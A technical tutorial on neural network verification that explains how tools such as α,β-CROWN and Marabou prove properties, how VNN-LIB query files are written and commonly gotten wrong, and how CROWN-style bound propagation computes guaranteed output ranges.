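# Using neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou

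## What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a trained network. The user supplies the network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier proves that the condition holds for every allowed input, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. Researchers have applied verifiers to collision-avoidance controllers for aircraft, image classifiers and job schedulers for computing clusters. Two of the best known are α,β-CROWN (also written alpha-beta-CROWN) and Marabou, which use very different methods.

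### A network as a function

Once training ends, a network is a fixed function. It takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and passes it through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums them, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear activation function. Most work on verification concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when its input z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs zero.

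A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show nearly everything that verifiers do. Let x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1], and let

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5 for every allowed input. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are four cases, and in each case y is a linear expression. The two sums are an old example in the field, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses them to explain a weakness of earlier methods.

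| z1 | z2 | y equals | Largest y | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | x1 = 1, any x2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | the whole case |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds with 0.5 to spare.

### Why samples cannot settle it

A few hundred random inputs would suggest the same answer without the four cases, since they would give values close to 2 and none above it, but they couldn't prove it. Three ReLU neurons can produce a spike of any height over an interval of any width, with an output of exactly zero on either side. So for any finite set of test inputs, some network passes every test and fails in a gap between two of them. Ruling out such a spike requires a limit on how far the output can move between samples, and computing that limit is already a form of verification.

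The gaps between tested inputs are wide in practice too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. An even grid of that many points over five inputs has only about seventeen values for each input.

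### Queries and answers

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general problem as a formula: for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)). Here f is the network, P describes the allowed inputs and Q is the condition on the outputs. Together they make up a query, which in practice the verifier receives as two files. A counterexample is an input x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q.

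Verifiers search for counterexamples, so their vocabulary can seem backwards at first. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while "unsat" means that none exists and the property holds. For the worked network, the verifier searches for an input in the square with y ≥ 2.5, and the correct answer is unsat. If the property were "y stays below 1.5", the correct answer would be sat, with (1, 0) as a counterexample, since y = 2 there.

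A verifier may also return "unknown", when its method has nothing left to try, or reach its time limit. Neither outcome is evidence for or against the network satisfying the property being checked. For VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a query with a time limit, and an unknown or a timeout earns no points.

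The ACAS Xu experiments produced every outcome except "unknown". One property required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, returned unsat for all 42 networks they tried, after roughly eight hours of computing in total. It timed out on a property about strong turns, whose input region covered the full range of distances, angles and speeds. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex returned sat for 35 networks, with a counterexample for each. The counterexamples were real, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the property was too strict. A verifier proves or refutes exactly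 the property in the query, which may not be the one the engineers wanted.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns unsat. The definition focuses on unsat because a sat answer is easy to check by running the counterexample through the network, whereas an unsat answer comes with no such input to test. Most soundness proofs also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers use rounded floating-point numbers. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its class.

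Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Many incomplete verifiers do better by computing a bound that is guaranteed to hold but may be far from any value the output reaches. In the worked network, z1 and z2 each have a maximum of 2, so y cannot exceed 4, but this does not show that y stays below 2.5. The bound is loose because z1 and z2 reach 2 at different corners of the square, and a method that looks at each neuron separately cannot take this into account.

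### Local robustness

Researchers most often verify local robustness, which means that the network's classification stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a network is robust at an input x0 with label y0 if y0 gets the highest score for every x′ that differs from x0 by at most ε in each coordinate. For an image, every pixel may shift by up to ε independently of the rest. A counterexample is any such x′ for which another class scores at least as high as y0, so a ten-class problem requires comparing y0 with each of the nine other classes.

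Verifying small regions around known examples is appealing partly because nobody can write down what a picture of a pedestrian is. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the set of realistic inputs has no precise mathematical definition, and that people approximate it with such regions. The resulting guarantee is local, so a proof for one box around one image doesn't cover images outside that box.

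Proofs of robustness are easy to confuse with two other kinds of evidence. The first is adversarial testing, or falsification, in which a program searches for a counterexample. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most reduces the correct class's score, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Finding a counterexample proves that the network is not robust in that region, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust. *SoundnessBench* (2024), for example, contains networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that strong attacks miss.

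*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses the minimum distortion of an input, which is the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If an attack succeeds at radius 0.03, the minimum distortion is at most 0.03. If a verifier proves robustness at radius 0.01, the minimum distortion is at least 0.01. Better attacks can only lower the upper bound, and better proofs can only raise the lower bound.

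Statistical certification instead bounds the probability that an input fails. If a million random inputs from a region all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million of the region's inputs fail. Such methods need no access to the weights and can handle very large models, but, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes, their reliability depends on the sampling distribution. A region that passes may also still contain failures, and an attacker needs only one and does not look for it by sampling at random.

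Randomized smoothing, the best-known statistical method, also changes which network the guarantee covers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that returns whichever class the original picks most often under random noise, and they certify the new classifier, not the original. This worked on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset where no other certified defence had then proved feasible. Hybrid methods also exist. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, take a distribution over inputs and compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. For a controller facing sensor noise, this probability may well be more useful to know.

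### Why exact answers are expensive

The table of four cases is already a complete verification method. Each case fixes which neurons are on and which are off, which makes the network linear. A linear program, an optimisation problem that fast algorithms can solve, can then decide whether the case contains a counterexample. However, there can be too many cases to check. A neuron is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the region, and n unstable neurons allow up to 2^n on/off patterns. The worked network has two unstable neurons and four patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which would allow up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns if all were unstable.

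Not every pattern can occur. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses the fact that m neurons in one layer with d inputs cut the input space into at most on the order of m^d pieces. For example, ten neurons on two inputs give at most 56 pieces, against 1,024 conceivable patterns. This meaningfully reduces the number of patterns to check when the input is five sensor readings, but hardly reduces it when the input is an image of several thousand pixels.

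A cleverer method probably can't avoid the enumeration in general, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Katz and colleagues announced the result for ReLU networks in 2017. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired gaps in both halves of their proof.

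The first half shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the evidence, but they did not show that a counterexample of manageable length always exists, which is a gap because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLU neurons are on and off, which takes one bit per neuron. A linear program can then check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

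The second half shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete puzzle. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". The encoding gives each variable one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and proceeds as follows:

- The negation of x is 1 − x.
- The clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
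- The output adds up the m clauses, so it equals m exactly when every clause is true.

The last step is to stop the inputs from taking values such as 1/2. Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 1/2 gives 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 and require it to be zero, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Any verifier that could always answer such queries quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

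Proving that a property holds for every input, as Marabou and α,β-CROWN do, is the complement of finding a counterexample. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes this problem as coNP-complete. A sat answer comes with a short witness, but no one knows a form of evidence for unsat answers that is always short, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

All of this concerns the worst case, and people don't normally train networks that encode logic puzzles. Hardness does not always depend on delicately aligned weights, though. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, that some networks stay hard to verify even after independent random noise is added to every weight and bias. The theorem still starts from a network that an adversary has chosen, and Soltanalian does not claim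 that typical trained networks are hard. The theory rules out a verifier that is always fast, but it does not establish how often a good one succeeds on networks that people care about. The ACAS Xu runs give some reason for optimism, because Katz and colleagues often found that after they had fixed about 10% of the ReLU neurons as on or off, the states of all the others followed.

### Two families of tools

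Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built at Stanford in 2017 by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, with rules for ReLU neurons. Reluplex treats a query as a set of constraints and checks whether any assignment of numbers satisfies them all. Marabou has since replaced Reluplex's core procedure but is still a constraint solver. α,β-CROWN developed from CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. CROWN uses bound propagation, which passes guaranteed upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer and is fast but incomplete. Later versions ran on graphics processors (GPUs), and in 2021 Wang and colleagues made the method complete by systematically splitting undecided cases. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP that year and again in 2026, when Marabou was not among the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues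 list.

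## Writing the question: ONNX models and VNN-LIB files

A verifier takes a query as two files. The network is in ONNX, a format that PyTorch and most other machine-learning frameworks can export. The property is in VNN-LIB, a format that verification researchers designed for their own tools. An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of standard operations and their weights. The graph for the example network has three steps: a matrix multiplication that turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), a ReLU, and a second matrix multiplication that adds the two results.

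VNN-LIB takes its syntax from SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose constraint solvers. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes version 1.0, which combines SMT-LIB constraints with 21 ONNX operators. Demarchi and colleagues chose operators whose behaviour they considered well understood, and left residual and recurrent networks for later. The image benchmarks in the VNN-COMP competition have nonetheless included residual networks since at least 2022.

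### The file describes a counterexample

This is the worked network's query in version 1.0:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

; the allowed inputs
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; the violation
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X_0 is x1 and X_1 is x2. The operator comes before its arguments, and all the assertions must hold at once. The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5, so the last assertion states the opposite, that y is at least 2.5. An input that satisfies all five assertions is a counterexample, and unsat means that none exists.

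In a competition file, the output condition defines the counterexample, as Ladner and colleagues explain, whereas the format's 2023 description by Demarchi and colleagues presents it as the set of safe outputs. The 2023 example is a cruise controller whose acceleration should stay between −3 and 1, and it lists those limits as the constraint. If a competition file listed the same limits, a verifier would search for an input that produces an acceptable acceleration, and would presumably find one at once. The correct condition for the competition is that Y_0 is below −3 or above 1.

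Local robustness needs the same reversal. Suppose that a ten-class network should assign an image to class 3. The file then lists nine possible violations, one for each other class:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_0 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_4 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_5 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_6 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_7 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_8 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_9 Y_3))
))
```

The "and" around a single comparison keeps the file in the form that competition tools expect, which is a disjunction of conjunctions. The "or" is needed because nine separate assertions would all have to hold for the same image, so class 3 would have to score lowest or tie for lowest. That rarely happens, so a verifier could correctly return unsat for a network that misclassifies half the region.

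The input half of such a file has two bounds per pixel, which makes 1,568 assertions for a 28 × 28 greyscale image. Few people write these by hand. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* describes verifier queries as very hard to read or write. Vehicle is a specification language whose compiler generates them from a shorter, more readable statement. For a robustness benchmark, a twenty-line script is usually enough to generate the file.

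### What version 1.0 could not express

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output. It has no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Benchmark authors who wanted to check richer properties had to build part of the property into the network.

LinearizeNN is a benchmark about an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. It approximates the neural controller with several linear models, and the property to prove is that the controller's output stays within a margin of each model's prediction. That prediction depends on the input, so the limit on the output changes with the input. Citing the limits of VNN-LIB, LinearizeNN adds a skip connection that carries the inputs past the hidden layers to the output, and then a linear layer that calculates the required expression.

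Suppose the property for the worked network is that y stays below x1 + 1.5. A skip connection carries x1 to a final layer that calculates y − x1, and the query asserts that this output is at least 1.5. The answer is unsat, because y − x1 never exceeds 1 on the square.

The ml4acopf benchmark puts far more into the network. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid at the lowest cost, and the properties limit how badly a prediction may violate physical and engineering constraints, such as the balance of power at each junction. Checking these constraints requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not have. The benchmark therefore adds a second component to the network to calculate the violations, and the query only has to limit that component's output. The original predictor uses nothing harder than matrix multiplication and ReLU, but the verifier must also handle the trigonometric,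 quadratic and sigmoid functions in the combined network.

Monotonicity is also awkward, because it compares two runs of one network. The NN4Sys benchmark includes networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return, and a larger input should give a larger estimate. To express this in version 1.0, one builds a single network containing two copies of the original. For the worked network, the merged version could take x1, x2 and an increase d, and output both f(x1, x2) and f(x1 + d, x2). Monotonicity is violated if the first output exceeds the second.

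*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to merging. First, merging loses the information that the halves are copies, so the verifier cannot reuse bounds from one half in the other. In the worked example, merging increases the number of ReLU neurons from two to four and the number of on/off patterns from four to sixteen. Second, the verified file is no longer the file that runs in deployment, so a mistake in the merging script could invalidate a proof even if the verifier made no error. This seems the more serious problem because such a mistake could go unnoticed, whereas a slow answer is visible.

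### VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theory in May 2026. A file now contains the version number, one or more network declarations, and the assertions. Each declaration gives the type and shape of every input and output, and assertions refer to their elements by position, as in X[0,2].

The following query checks whether the network from the worked example can violate monotonicity in x1. The paired declarations come from an example by Roy and colleagues, with the shapes changed to match this network and assertions added. The listing omits the version line.

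```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

; both inputs lie in the square
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] -1.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,0] -1.0) (<= C[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] -1.0) (<= A[0,1] 1.0)))

; x1 rises or stays the same, x2 does not change
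(assert (>= C[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (== C[0,1] A[0,1]))

; the violation: the output falls
(assert (< D[0,0] B[0,0]))
```

The answer is unsat, since raising x1 raises both z1 and z2. The "equal-to" line specifies that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the verifier can reuse bounds. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A declaration can also name a hidden value, which lets a query constrain an encoder's output or an attention layer.

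Some workarounds would still be necessary. The new grammar would allow LinearizeNN's linear limits to be written directly, but it supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so ml4acopf would still need its sines and cosines inside the network. Every query also still has the form "does an input exist such that...", which cannot express a property like "for every state there is some safe action" unless a network already chooses the action.

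#### Types

Every number in a 2.0 query has a type, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. Version 2.0 does not convert between types, even where that would be safe, such as from 16-bit to 32-bit floating point. The constant 0.5 is valid when used with a float32 variable but would normally be an error with an integer variable.

The most important type is probably `real`. A float32 declaration describes the network as a computer runs it, with rounding. Many verifiers instead assume exact real arithmetic, so their unsat answers may be wrong for the deployed program. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers from the standard, so users can write `real` throughout a query and accept that risk. The monotonicity query above uses float32, so a verifier that supports only real arithmetic should decline it. It is too early to know whether tools will follow this strict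 rule.

#### Separating the language from ONNX

A VNN-LIB file refers to a network stored in a separate ONNX file, unlike an SMT-LIB file, which contains the whole problem. Its meaning therefore depends on the meaning of ONNX, which has no formal semantics and changes with each release. A working group has been writing a semantics for a safety-related subset of ONNX since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

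Roy and colleagues handle this with what they call a network theory, which lists the information VNN-LIB requires about a model format. It includes the available number types, the way to refer to a value inside a model, and the mathematical function that each model computes. They define the meaning of a query for any format that supplies this list. Given a set of models, the query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes every assertion true when the models compute the other declared values from those inputs. A new ONNX release requires a new network theory but no change to VNN-LIB. The `real` type applies the same idea by substituting a theory in which every number is real.

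The definition of what a query means is rigorous, but it depends on a definition of what the network means, and nobody has finished one for floating-point ONNX models. Until someone does, the closest substitute is the behaviour of a particular program. In the 2026 competition, that program was a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which the organisers used to check every counterexample.

The team also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs and definitions. This rules out inconsistencies between the grammar, types and semantics. It also gives other researchers a basis for proving that a parser or verifier treats queries correctly, but it does not show that any existing verifier is correct.

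#### Parsers and adoption

The team released parsers for C++, Python and Julia so that tools would read the standard in the same way. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, reports that these parsers ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. He also planned to have a team of students offer upgrades to tool developers.

The Python package, *VNN-LIB Python*, checks types and can convert a query to the disjunctive form that older competition tools expect. Package releases numbered 1.0 read VNN-LIB 2.0, and release 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0. Old files may need small edits to work with VNN-LIB 2.0. For instance, the 2.0 grammar requires at least two arguments after "and", so the robustness block above would not parse without changes.

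A verifier does not have to support every feature. VNN-LIB 2.0 defines a "supports" command that reports which features a tool accepts, and *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports so that users can search for a tool by operator or type of arithmetic.

Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 in the 2026 competition was quick, although much of it was optional. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and tools fell back to 1.0 when they could not read something in 2.0, so a good result in that track does not show that a tool handles the new features. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on pairs of isomorphic networks, both built from ACAS Xu. These four account for 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. The organisers aim to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

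### Mistakes that make an answer meaningless

A file can parse without errors and still describe the wrong problem. If the resulting wrong answer is sat, the user can usually spot the mistake because the counterexample looks odd. A wrong unsat comes with no counterexample to inspect, so the checks below matter most when the verifier reports success.

#### A reversed inequality

Suppose a user wants to prove that the worked network's output stays below −1, but writes the property itself, Y_0 ≤ −1, instead of its violation. The output is never negative, so the verifier returns unsat, and the user concludes that the property holds even though every input violates it.

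Differing score conventions cause the same error. Most classifiers choose the class with the highest score, but the competition's ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest, so a robustness query for them needs ≤ where one for an image classifier needs ≥. MathWorks distributes a version with the outputs multiplied by −1. Its guide, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, accordingly changes one of the verifier's settings from "max" to "min".

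The check uses two queries with known answers. The first sets the threshold slightly below the network's output on one allowed input, so the verifier must return sat. The second sets the threshold far above any plausible output, so the verifier must return unsat. For the worked network, thresholds of 1.5 and 100 would do. If the inequality is reversed, the second query returns sat.

#### Missing input normalisation

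Engineers usually shift and rescale inputs before training, so a network may never have been trained on distances in feet. The documentation of the specification platform CAISAR states one ACAS Xu property for aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart. The competition's networks take that distance minus 19,791.091, divided by 60,261, which gives a range from about −0.3035 to −0.2986. If the file gave the distance in feet, the verifier would analyse the network at inputs thousands of times larger than any it was trained on, and it might well prove the property for those inputs instead of the intended ones.

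Output thresholds may also need to be normalized. With the ACAS Xu constants that MathWorks lists, an output threshold of 1,500 becomes about 3.99. A robustness radius has to be divided by the scale but not shifted. For example, if the preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 2/255 becomes 8/255.

One can check the query by normalising a few real records as the deployed system does and confirming that they fall inside the query's bounds and produce the expected outputs. One can also build the normalisation into the first layer. If the network computes Wx + b after subtracting m from each input and dividing by r, then dividing each column of W by its r and replacing b with b − W(m/r) gives a layer that accepts the original units. The query can then use feet, which makes it much easier to review.

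#### The wrong axis order

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values whether they are listed by colour channel or pixel by pixel. If the network and the query use different orders, the verifier does not crash, because every variable in the query still exists, but the input region surrounds a scrambled image.

VNN-LIB 1.0 gives contradictory rules for numbering the elements of an array. Demarchi and colleagues allow a single running index and specify row-major order, in which the last position changes fastest, but their formula makes the first position change fastest. In an array of two rows and three columns, the second element of the first row is number 1 in row-major order and number 2 by the formula, counting from zero. Version 2.0 avoids the running index, but its shape check still cannot detect swapped axes of equal length, such as the height and width of a square image. Importing a model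 can also reorder the axes, so NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* tells users to state the order when they load a file into NNV.

The best way to check a finished query is to reconstruct the image from it by taking the midpoint of each pair of bounds and arranging the midpoints in the shape that the ONNX model expects. The image should look right when displayed, and the model should predict the right class for it. An image that is not symmetrical makes a swap of height and width obvious.

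#### An empty input set

If the input assertions contradict each other, no counterexample can exist, so the verifier correctly returns unsat whatever the network does. The property then holds vacuously. A small mistake can cause this. The ACAS Xu property above requires the other aircraft's heading to be at least 3.10 radians, and the maximum heading is π, about 3.14. Rounding the lower bound up to 3.2 would exclude every possible heading.

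To test for this, you can replace the output condition with one that every output satisfies, such as Y_0 ≥ −1000 for the worked network, and run the query again. The answer must be sat. If the input set is a union of boxes, each box needs its own test, because a single non-empty box makes the whole query sat. An output condition can also contradict itself, for example by requiring Y_0 to be above 2.5 and below 2. You can catch this by making up an output that should count as a violation and checking by hand that it satisfies the assertions.

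#### An export that differs from the trained model

A verifier proves properties of the network in the ONNX file, which may not compute the same function as the original model. A common cause of a mismatch is exporting the model in training mode, in which dropout switches off neurons at random and batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch. Conversion can also omit preprocessing done outside the model, or replace an operation with one that behaves slightly differently.

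The following script compares the worked network in PyTorch, here called `net`, with its exported file on 1,000 random inputs from the square:

```python
import onnxruntime as ort
import torch

net.eval()
session = ort.InferenceSession("worked.onnx")
name = session.get_inputs()[0].name

gap = 0.0
for x in 2 * torch.rand(1000, 1, 2) - 1:
    exported = session.run(None, {name: x.numpy()})[0]
    original = net(x).detach().numpy()
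    gap = max(gap, abs(exported - original).max())
print(gap)
```

For a network this small, a gap of around one part in a million is ordinary rounding, and a gap of 0.01 means the export is wrong. For a real model, the comparison should also include test data and the corners of the query's region. It still checks only a sample of inputs, so it can miss a difference that appears only on rare ones.

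Many verifiers then convert the ONNX file again into their own format, which could also change the network. When the answer is sat, running the counterexample through the original trained model tests every step at once. When the answer is unsat, the closest equivalent is to make the property stricter until the verifier returns sat, then run that counterexample through the original model. In the worked example, this could mean lowering the network's limit from 2.5 to 1.5. Roy and colleagues also recommend recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions with every result, because the same file can have a different meaning under a later version.

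## How bound propagation computes guaranteed output ranges

α,β-CROWN begins a query with a gradient attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, the verifier computes limits on the outputs by bound propagation, and it stops there if those limits already prove the property. For the worked network, that requires a guaranteed upper limit on y below 2.5.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. ReLU then applies to both limits. On the worked network:

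- z1 = x1 + x2 lies in [-2, 2], and so does z2 = x1 − x2
- ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2) each lie in [0, 2]
- y lies in [0, 4]

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but a bound of 4 is too loose to prove the property. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general weakness of intervals, which include combinations of neuron values that the network cannot produce, even though each value is possible on its own.

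### CROWN

CROWN avoids some of this loss by recording how the output depends on the inputs. This dependence stays linear through linear layers, but not through an unstable ReLU neuron, whose input z ranges from l below zero to u above zero. CROWN therefore bounds the output of each unstable neuron between two straight lines in z.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so this line never falls below it. Its slope is u/(u − l) and it is zero at z = l, which gives

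ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. If z is positive, αz is at most z, and if z is negative, αz is at most 0, so the line never rises above the graph. A stable neuron needs no approximation, because it either copies its input or outputs zero.

In the worked network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting this for each neuron gives

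y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2.

The two x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic cannot use. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still does not prove the property.

#### The recursion in matrix form

For a deeper network, CROWN repeats this substitution from the output back to the input. Let layer k compute z_k = W_k·a_(k−1) + b_k and then a_k = ReLU(z_k), with a_0 = x, and let the last layer m have no ReLU. CROWN keeps a row of coefficients Λ and a constant d such that f(x) ≤ Λ·a_k + d. It starts with Λ = W_m and d = b_m, and for k = m − 1 down to 1 it computes:

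```
Λ⁺ = max(Λ, 0)    Λ⁻ = min(Λ, 0)      (entry by entry)
M  = Λ⁺ diag(s) + Λ⁻ diag(α)
d  = d + Λ⁺ t + M b_k
Λ  = M W_k
```

For an unstable neuron, the upper line has slope s = u/(u − l) and intercept t = −ul/(u − l). An active neuron has s = α = 1 and t = 0, and an inactive one has s = α = t = 0. An upper bound on the output uses the upper line for neurons with positive coefficients and the lower line for those with negative coefficients, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

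The result is a linear upper bound, f(x) ≤ Λx + d. If each input can move by up to ε from a centre x0, the maximum of this bound is Λx0 + d plus ε times the sum of the absolute values in Λ. In the worked network, Λ starts as (1, 1), M is (1/2, 1/2), and the final values are Λ = (1, 0) and d = 2, which give the bound x1 + 2 again. A lower bound uses the same recursion with the two lines swapped, so M = Λ⁺ diag(α) + Λ⁻ diag(s), and Λ⁻ t replaces Λ⁺ t.

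For local robustness, it is best to bound the difference between two class scores. Zhang and colleagues subtract one row of the last weight matrix from another before bound propagation starts, so that any dependence the two scores share can cancel.

### α-CROWN

The lower slopes have not mattered so far, because both output weights are positive and the upper bound uses only upper lines. They matter for the lower bound:

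y ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2 = (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −2 times the larger of the two slopes. With both slopes at 1, the guarantee is y ≥ −2, which is weaker than the y ≥ 0 that interval arithmetic gives. With both slopes at 0, the guarantee is y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum.

The original CROWN sets each slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU graph. On fully connected networks, Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger than an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. But the slope chosen for a neuron depends only on that neuron's l and u, not on how the output uses the neuron. In the worked network u equals |l|, so the rule sets the slope to 1, which gives the worse answer.

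Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead treat the slopes as parameters to optimise, which is the method now called α-CROWN. The lower bound becomes

max over α of ( min over allowed x of L(x, α) ),

where L is the linear function that the backward pass produces. (The published formula has the outer minimum and maximum the wrong way round.) The inner minimum has a closed form, and automatic differentiation supplies the gradient with respect to α. After each step the optimiser moves any slope that has left [0, 1] back to the nearest end. If both slopes in the worked network start at 1 and the step size is 0.25, the lower bound goes from −2 to −1.5, −1, −0.5 and then 0.

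All five numbers are valid bounds because every α between 0 and 1 gives a line below the ReLU graph. The verifier can therefore stop the optimisation at any step and keep the best bound so far. Rounding error aside, a badly tuned optimiser makes the bounds looser but still valid.

A linear program can impose both lower lines, 0 and z, together with the upper line, which encloses the ReLU graph in a triangle. α-CROWN uses only one lower line per neuron, but for fixed intermediate bounds the best α gives the same final bound as the linear program. It can also do better, because changing the slopes in early layers tightens the limits on later neurons and so shrinks their triangles. A linear program cannot adjust those limits while solving, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

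Xu and colleagues tested the method inside branch and bound on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. On their deepest network, an existing verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,855 seconds per property and timed out on 54% of them. Theirs, using the same basic heuristic for choosing splits, averaged 82 seconds and timed out on 1.6%. Some of that gain comes from bounding many subproblems at once on a GPU rather than from tighter bounds.

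### Intermediate bounds and what they cost

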